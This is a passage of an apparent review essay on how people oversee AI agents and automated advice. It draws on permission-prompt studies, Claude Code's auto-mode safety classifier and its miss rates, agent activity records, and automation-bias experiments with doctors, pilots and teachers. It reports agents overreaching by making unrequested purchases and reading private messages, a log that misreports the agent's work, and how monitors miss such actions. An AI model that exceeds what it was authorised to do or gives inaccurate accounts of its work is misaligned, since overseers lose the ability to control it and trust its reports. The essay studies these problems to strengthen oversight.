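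Another way to ask less often is to let users write rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked about every action. For a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. A third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things.

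| | Prompt for every action | Model filters the prompts | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide when prompted, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every unwanted action without blocking any necessary ones. The people who wrote rules felt about as much in control as the other groups.

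It is unclear why they approved so much. Some who would have refused had already chosen "never", so their refusals no longer appeared in the prompts, but that can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already been careful. Yan added participants to this group after the original random assignment, though the result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action remained reliable.

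In the group with filtered prompts, the model raised the share of prompts that concerned an overreaching action from 39% to 70% without hiding any such prompts, but people still blocked no more of these actions. This casts some doubt on the idea that fewer and better prompts will restore attention. However, 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, and unwanted actions were not rare even before filtering, at 39% of prompts.

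All three groups blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, and unwanted actions were common. Both should help people block unwanted actions. But the comparison is loose, because refusing a lounge pass requires no technical knowledge and may only mean the person doesn't want one.

### Approving less and interrupting more

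Many experienced developers stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. That share rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent before it stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

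Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they worked roughly this way. If this interpretation is correct, high approval rates make the loss of control look greater than it is, because experienced users supervise mainly by watching the agent and stepping in, not by reviewing each prompt.

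The more sceptical reading is that supervision has mostly declined. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often, since they still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Users who no longer see prompts also have to interrupt to give feedback they could previously have given by rejecting one, so part of the increase in interruptions may replace rejections without any extra vigilance.

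The reasons for interrupting somewhat support the sceptics. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five main reasons Anthropic lists, although such actions are rare and a few timely interruptions could matter a great deal. Interrupting works better for errors that unfold slowly. A developer who watches an agent take the wrong approach to a bug has minutes to step in, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it.

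### Automated checks in place of prompts

Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit its current project without a check. For most other actions, including shell commands, a second model first checks what the action would do and whether the user has authorised it.

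Like any alert, this check trades false alarms against missed problems. A fast first stage is deliberately oversensitive and flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged, which cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4% but also makes the check miss more. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both.

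Suppose that 10 in 10,000 checked actions are dangerous, as in the earlier worked example. At these rates, both stages together would block about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless actions. The blocks would have a low precision of about 17%, but a prompt for every action would have a precision of only 0.1%. A wrongful block also causes little disruption, because the agent usually tries another approach without involving the user. The harness goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

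Results from real use agree with those of the tester experiment. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Looking only at flagged sessions could also distort the comparison if the flagging worked better in one mode than the other.

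Whether an automated check improves control depends on what it replaces. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and for those users an automated check is a clear gain. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, which provides such a check, it conceded that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who studies every command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

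The check's mistakes also suggest that people could be most useful in clarifying what they have agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Users know what they agreed to, so asking about their intentions might work better than asking them to approve another line of code.

Users who rely on auto mode will get less practice at reviewing commands, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described. When repeated blocks bring the prompts back, these users will have to judge an unusual situation with little recent experience. They will at least know that the check has blocked the agent several times, which gives them a reason to read the next command carefully.

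## Explanations and activity records for checking AI work

A user who lets an agent work without approving each action can still check the result at the end. Many agents provide an activity record for this purpose, which lists their steps, reasons and sources and which researchers call a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies at Microsoft on how well people find errors with such records. With a redesigned record, people found errors somewhat faster but didn't find more of them, and they felt more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

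### Small errors in long records

All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Its screen shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions and a series of screenshots. During a task, users can watch the browser, take control of it or edit the plan.

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, ran several tasks at once. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium answers.

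The errors were easy to overlook. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added and the participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. For most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible on the screen.

The aquarium question was about two adults and two children, aged five and two, visiting four times in a year. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Ticket prices also varied by day, and these three disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Only two of the 12 participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other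 happened to be watching at the right moment.

Some invented prices show how much these details can matter. Suppose that a family pass costs $300 and the two-year-old gets in free.

| Ticket prices | Cost of four visits | Saving with the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's figures: adults $35, child $25 (a guess) | $380 | $80 |
| Same day, real child's price of $20 | $360 | $60 |
| Cheaper days: adults $30, child $20 | $320 | $20 |
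| Cheaper days, with $5 off each ticket for residents | $260 | −$40 |

The agent's arithmetic is correct, and most people would also look up the prices, multiply by four and subtract. But a local family that goes on cheaper days would lose $40 on the pass instead of saving the $80 it expected.

Several participants focused on the final answer or opened the record only if something looked unlikely. A saving of $80 looks plausible, so it would give them little reason to check. They found the record long, repetitive, and hard to pick up again after working on something else. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Not every uncorrected error was a lapse, though. Another participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought five was probably enough.

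### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and kept the full record available beside them. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation display explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had satisfied.

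Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished answers. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong answers | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Correct judgements of right answers | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

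The specification had the best result but took the longest. Each display was tested with different tasks and only two wrong answers, so one error that was unusually hard to spot could explain the whole gap between 39% and 65%.

The participants' reasons are more useful than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." A sensible plan is some evidence of a correct result, but an agent can carry it out badly, and a summary may hide the mistakes. In the recipe task, a box labelled "collect the appetizers" would look the same whether or not the agent had scrolled down the page. Other participants were reassured by the screenshot for each claim, though they didn't always look at them all.

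It is also hard to tell from an activity record what the agent failed to do. One participant in the third study reported being able to check particular facts but having to trust that the agent's search was complete. The specification helped a little, because it could show that the agent had looked for something and not found it.

Hiding the process also caused problems. Some participants felt lost with the specification and turned to the full record eight times, compared with four times with the flowchart. On average, participants liked the full record least of the four options but ranked it best for checking an answer. They seem to have known the detail mattered but disliked reading it.

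### A faster display that caught no more errors

The researchers then combined the specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, and icons showed whether the agent had met each requirement, contradicted it or left it unresolved. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web themselves.

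The counts in this table follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
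| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Participants caught 13 wrong answers and missed 11 with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people using the original display had rejected.

The study reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Accuracy improved by 0.18, the time needed to catch an error fell by 0.65, and confidence after missing an error rose by 0.85.

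The rise in confidence matters most for people who recheck an answer only when they feel unsure. With the original display, participants felt less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so doubt was a useful sign of error. With the new display, they felt about equally confident about both.

Samples this small can show that experienced users miss errors of this kind, but they cannot precisely measure a display's effect. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which covers anything from moderate harm to a large improvement. Even if the new display had raised the catch rate from 54% to 65%, there would have been a nearly one-in-five chance that participants caught 13 or fewer of 24 errors. The interval for time includes zero, and the interval for confidence barely excludes it (0.01 to 1.88). The confidence result is also based on only 11 misses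 per display, some of which may come from the same person. The rise in confidence is therefore a plausible warning sign that needs to be tested in a larger study.

The green ticks may have contributed to it. The researchers filled in the display from the agent's own account, so it showed a tick for any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting. In a commercial product, software would have to write these summaries, and it could add more errors.

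The experiment may also have understated how useful the display can be. Participants could redo the task in a browser, which may have reduced the display's effect on the results, and few people would do that for a minor question at home. The tasks also had a single accepted answer, but a list of assumptions is most useful when the right answer depends on the user, such as when a family qualifies for a resident discount.

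### Earlier experiments on explanations

Similar problems appeared in experiments with much simpler systems. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people over four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw how the model worked, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom.

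People who could see the formula behind a simple model of apartment prices were better at guessing its predictions than people who couldn't. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. Both groups then saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. Those who could see the formula corrected this mistake less, even though the formula showed that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000.

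Information overload is one likely explanation, since people busy with the numbers may not have noticed the odd layout. Those who understood the model could also predict its inflated price, and they may have stayed close to it. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, the researchers told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This improved their estimates, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The warning helped more than the formula did, but a real system would first have to recognise which cases are unusual.

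Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a flaw in the evidence that explanations improve decisions. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the AI was considerably more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, while the AI alone managed 87% and the two together 75%. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will raise their accuracy, even if they become no better at spotting its mistakes.

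Researchers tested 1,626 people with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Accuracy rose to 89% when people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and was 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

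Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned from this to rely on it less. The researchers also tried showing the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

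### When checking costs less than doing

People may accept an AI's answer without checking because checking takes effort and often changes nothing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) tested this idea by varying the effort and reward involved in checking. When the task was harder, people used explanations more, and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied on the AI more. A bonus for correct answers reduced over-reliance. Some people gave up money to have an AI with clearer explanations.

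This result is compatible with Bansal's if the two kinds of explanation saved different amounts of work. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, so showing it makes checking worthwhile. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a beer review positive saves little work, because the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the AI missed something. For the aquarium question, a note that the agent had guessed the child's ticket price would take seconds to read. A list of forty browser actions might take longer to check than looking up the prices again.

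The Microsoft results allow a rough estimate of how long checking takes and how many errors it misses. Suppose an agent answers 100 such questions and gets 30 wrong, and a user checks them all as well as the participants did with the new display. The user would spend about six hours, catch 16 of the errors and accept 84 answers, of which 14 would be wrong. If each question takes ten minutes by hand, redoing the 16 rejected ones brings the total to about nine hours, compared with almost 17 without the agent. The time saved may justify the remaining errors for a recipe list but not for a tax return. Users could also catch a smaller share of errors in practice, because half of the answers in the study were wrong and people tend to miss errors more often when they are rare.

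Explanations may be more useful to experts, who have the knowledge to test them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received either a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group with a plain diagnosis.

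Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors recognise the AI's mistakes, but their figures only partly support this. When the AI was wrong, doctors followed it 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw a plain diagnosis, so the reasoning seems to have helped them avoid its mistakes no more than having no explanation did. Doctors who saw the list of five did clearly worse, following a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because such a list looks complete.

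The AI's accuracy also varied with the format. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis, a difference that can be worth up to five percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the quality of the advice. But it had no significant advantage on the cases where the advice was equally good or bad in every format. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where AI help mattered most, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

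### What the pooled studies found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to performance. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

In their results, people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people classified bird images correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, explanations are least likely to help people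 who are bad at the task.

Explanations can help in some settings and harm in others even when they show no effect on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and argue that participants rarely had a chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out whether their answers were right. When people received explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, the combination did better (g = 0.30), although the interval for that estimate includes zero.

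This account is promising, but none of the experiments randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Bansal and colleagues gave immediate feedback after every answer and still found no benefit from explanations. Feedback may also be scarce outside the laboratory; the family that buys the aquarium pass, for example, might never learn about the resident discount.

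Newer evidence is somewhat more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. Explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Bansal and colleagues criticised this kind of comparison, because an explanation that makes people agree with a stronger AI will improve their results without helping them catch its errors. The analysis was also exploratory. In the minority of comparisons that tested the AI by itself, people working with AI still did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

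### Do agents wear down their overseers' skills?

The experiments so far measure how well people check AI work on a given day. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this ability declines over time: "oversight degrades the overseer." Supervising an agent requires knowledge of the task, attention to what the agent is doing and a readiness to question it. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to all three, and expect the problem to grow as agents improve.

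Mitchell and colleagues also foresee a possible feedback loop, though they give no evidence that it has happened. Developers train and evaluate models partly on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training may reward agents for producing plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer. This depends on developers treating approval as proof of good work.

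The evidence for the decline in skill is mostly indirect. It includes research on other kinds of automation, reports of weaker skills after long use of AI, and developers' complaints that reviewing an agent's work is stultifying. One study found reduced connectivity between brain regions while people wrote essays with a language model. That may only mean that they were making less effort at the time, and it is weak evidence of how well they would later spot an agent's error. Studies also show experienced programmers taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts weaken oversight, but programmers may have taken them long before they used agents.

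A direct test would track for several months whether people who supervise agents catch fewer errors than similar people who do the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such study. The argument also combines inattention with loss of skill, which can occur separately. A reviewer who has stopped paying attention by the afternoon may recover after a break, but one who no longer knows how to do the task needs practice. The Microsoft participants missed errors within an hour of first using the agent, so people can check poorly without having lost skill.

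Their case is still plausible, because people lose skills they don't use. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow as they happen. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it does not show that they will fail to adapt. Some may even become better supervisors if they regularly learn which of their judgements were wrong, as Berger's results suggest.

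Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, that they regularly do some of the work unaided, and that employers plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The apartment experiments give some support to the first recommendation. Employers could also use the other two to gather the missing evidence. They could randomly assign some reviewers to work without the agent one day a week, plant the same errors in everyone's queue, and compare how many each group catches after six months.

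## Doctors, teachers and child-welfare screeners given wrong AI advice

People often follow wrong advice from a machine even when they can see the evidence against it. Researchers have found this among students, pilots, doctors and teachers. Staff at a child-abuse hotline coped better with faulty risk scores, probably because they knew things about each family that the scores left out.

### The first experiments

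In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on cockpit tasks. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first to directly compare people doing such tasks with and without a computer aid.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and told them what to do. The aid was right on 88 of 100 events, stayed silent on six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always correct.

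Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors), and nearly a quarter followed all six. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the averages behind these rates.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
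|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid received no instructions, so they got the six events in the third row right by default.

The aid improved performance overall because it was usually right. A correct prompt raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, and a failure lowered it by about 52. At those rates, the aid would stop improving overall performance if it failed on about one event in five. This assumes that students would rely on a worse aid just as heavily and that every event matters equally, but in a real cockpit, shutting down the wrong engine could matter more than dozens of correct button presses.

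Professional pilots made the same kind of error on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, when an automated message falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, but Aviation Today reports that nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

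The students in the simulator seem to have made errors because they didn't check the gauges, rather than because they checked and trusted the aid more. They underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. To test the two explanations, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine flying a damaged aircraft whose computer and gauges indicated problems in different engines, and told them how reliable each source was. These students showed no general preference for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source. However, comparing two sources on paper is much easier than scanning gauges while steering.

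A preference for action may also have contributed. In two other scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, one source recommended stopping the machine and the other reported no problem. People tended to follow whichever source called for action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the flight simulator, the wrong instructions usually called for action when the gauges implied that students should do nothing.

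In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Students whose training had explained omission and commission errors followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid hadn't announced. Students can check an instruction when it appears, but they get no cue to look for an event that the aid has missed.

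### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

Doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output were still vulnerable to its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 such doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions.

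Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free AI suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones.

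Only half of the suggestions in the second group were wrong. If those errors caused the whole difference, the doctors lost about 28 points on each affected case. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who did may have lost closer to 40 points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss wrong advice caused. Suppose doctors would score 75% on a case on their own, 85% with a correct suggestion and 57% with a wrong one. The two groups would differ by 28 points, but wrong advice would have lowered scores by only 18. The other 10 would be the benefit of correct advice, which doctors who ignored ChatGPT would also have missed.

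An experiment on mammograms has the same gap in its design but found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%. Unless the 12 mammograms were far harder than the rest, the lack of good advice can't explain drops this large.

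Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a more basic objection to calling such results automation bias. Wrong information from any source misleads people. A doctor who hears a confident wrong diagnosis from a colleague, or reads a laboratory result that belongs to another patient, will also make more mistakes.

These two studies compared wrong advice with right advice, so their results cannot answer that objection. Skitka and her colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice, which shows whether the advice did harm, but not whether it mattered that a machine gave it. To find that out, researchers have to give people the same wrong advice and vary only its apparent source. If people defer to machines in particular, training about AI might help, but if they defer to anything that looks authoritative, they need a better way to check the advice.

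### The same wrong grade from an AI or a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran such a test on 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. In one version four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what grade the exercise deserved.

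When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. The paper's headline figure of a 22% larger gap for AI suggestions comes from a statistical adjustment that raises the difference from 0.2 to 0.3 points. When the suggestion was too lenient, the gaps were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

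These numbers mostly support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The suggested grade was always three points off, and every group corrected about half of that error or less. For harsh suggested grades, the AI label accounts for less than a fifth of the remaining error, and for lenient ones it made no clear difference. However, no group graded without a suggestion. Some teachers may give partial credit whatever they are told, and an online survey gave them little reason to think hard about the grade.

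Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI grades stand because they saw the AI as competent. This explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions and gave those ratings after grading. The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the estimates for these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

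Danish doctors reacted to an AI label in the opposite way. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 of them to estimate the chance that patients described on screen had a urinary tract infection. The doctors then saw a positive or negative result and estimated again. Some believed the result came from an AI tool, and others believed it came from a dipstick, the cheap urine test they used every day. The researchers told both groups that the method detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of uninfected patients. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third hardly responded to it.

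The dipstick comparison shows how much doctors should defer to the AI. At that accuracy, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one cuts them to a third, so an estimated 50% chance of infection should rise to 67% or fall to 25%. The doctors allowed for the greater strength of a negative result when they thought they were reading a dipstick. They gave too little weight to negative results from the AI, and so prescribed antibiotics more often after those than after negative dipsticks.

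An AI label can make people more or less deferential to advice, depending on the task and perhaps on what they are used to. Wrong AI advice is harmful either way. A colleague's mistake usually affects a few patients, but a faulty system could give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

### Forming a view first

Asking people to record their own answer before they see the AI's is a popular remedy because it forces them to think about the case. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for people who supervise AI agents, and the apartment experiments gave it some support, but it did not help doctors who listened to heart sounds.

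Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students. Each participant judged 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that was supposedly 96% accurate. The researchers lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. In the final block, the picture of the sound wave also didn't match the audio, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

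Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance. The published figures imply a 95% interval for the effect of classifying first that runs from a gain of about 2 percentage points to a loss of 27, so any benefit in that block was probably small.

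The group's first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so many participants must have started with the right answer and then changed it. Switching was more reasonable than it may seem. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of recordings unaided and makes different mistakes from the AI. With only two possible answers, the doctor and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

| AI's real accuracy | Disagreements in ten recordings | Chance that the AI is right in a disagreement |
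|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

A doctor who believes the advertised accuracy should usually defer to the AI, since it would be right in about six of every seven disagreements. A large rise in disagreements suggests that the AI has broken down. People who write down their own answer first are best placed to notice this rise, but they also need to know whose errors are causing it, and nobody told the participants which answers were correct.

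Participants seem to have blamed themselves. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's answer, confidence in their first answers fell faster than trust in the AI, even though the accuracy of those answers did not decline. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 42% of those who saw the AI's answer first said they had noticed a decline, compared with 33% of those who answered first.

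Schlicker and colleagues caution that the experiment always presented the blocks in the same order and compressed a breakdown into 40 recordings. Real faults may be more gradual and harder to spot. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect them because they can monitor results across many doctors. A hospital that recorded doctors' first answers could count disagreements automatically, so recording them would be useful even if it doesn't help the individual doctor.

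### A traffic light on each suggestion

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues, the group behind the Pakistani trial, then tried to help doctors decide which suggestions to doubt. As before, the doctors had AI training and received six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors. All 72 doctors could consult the suggestions, and half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

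A nudge normally changes how a choice looks without adding facts or removing options, like putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. The traffic light also added information. It averaged the ratings of three language models from different families, so a doctor who saw a red light was in effect getting a second opinion on that case. Doctors could not have worked out which three suggestions were wrong from ChatGPT's general accuracy. The trial tested the two cues together, but the traffic light seems likely to have accounted for most of their effect.

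This method probably works less well in practice than it did in the experiment, because people had put the errors into ChatGPT's suggestions and other models were unlikely to make the same ones. Different models may make some of the same mistakes on real cases, perhaps because they learned from similar texts. If three models all approve a wrong diagnosis, the doctor sees a green light and has even less reason to look again.

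### Faulty risk scores at a child-abuse hotline

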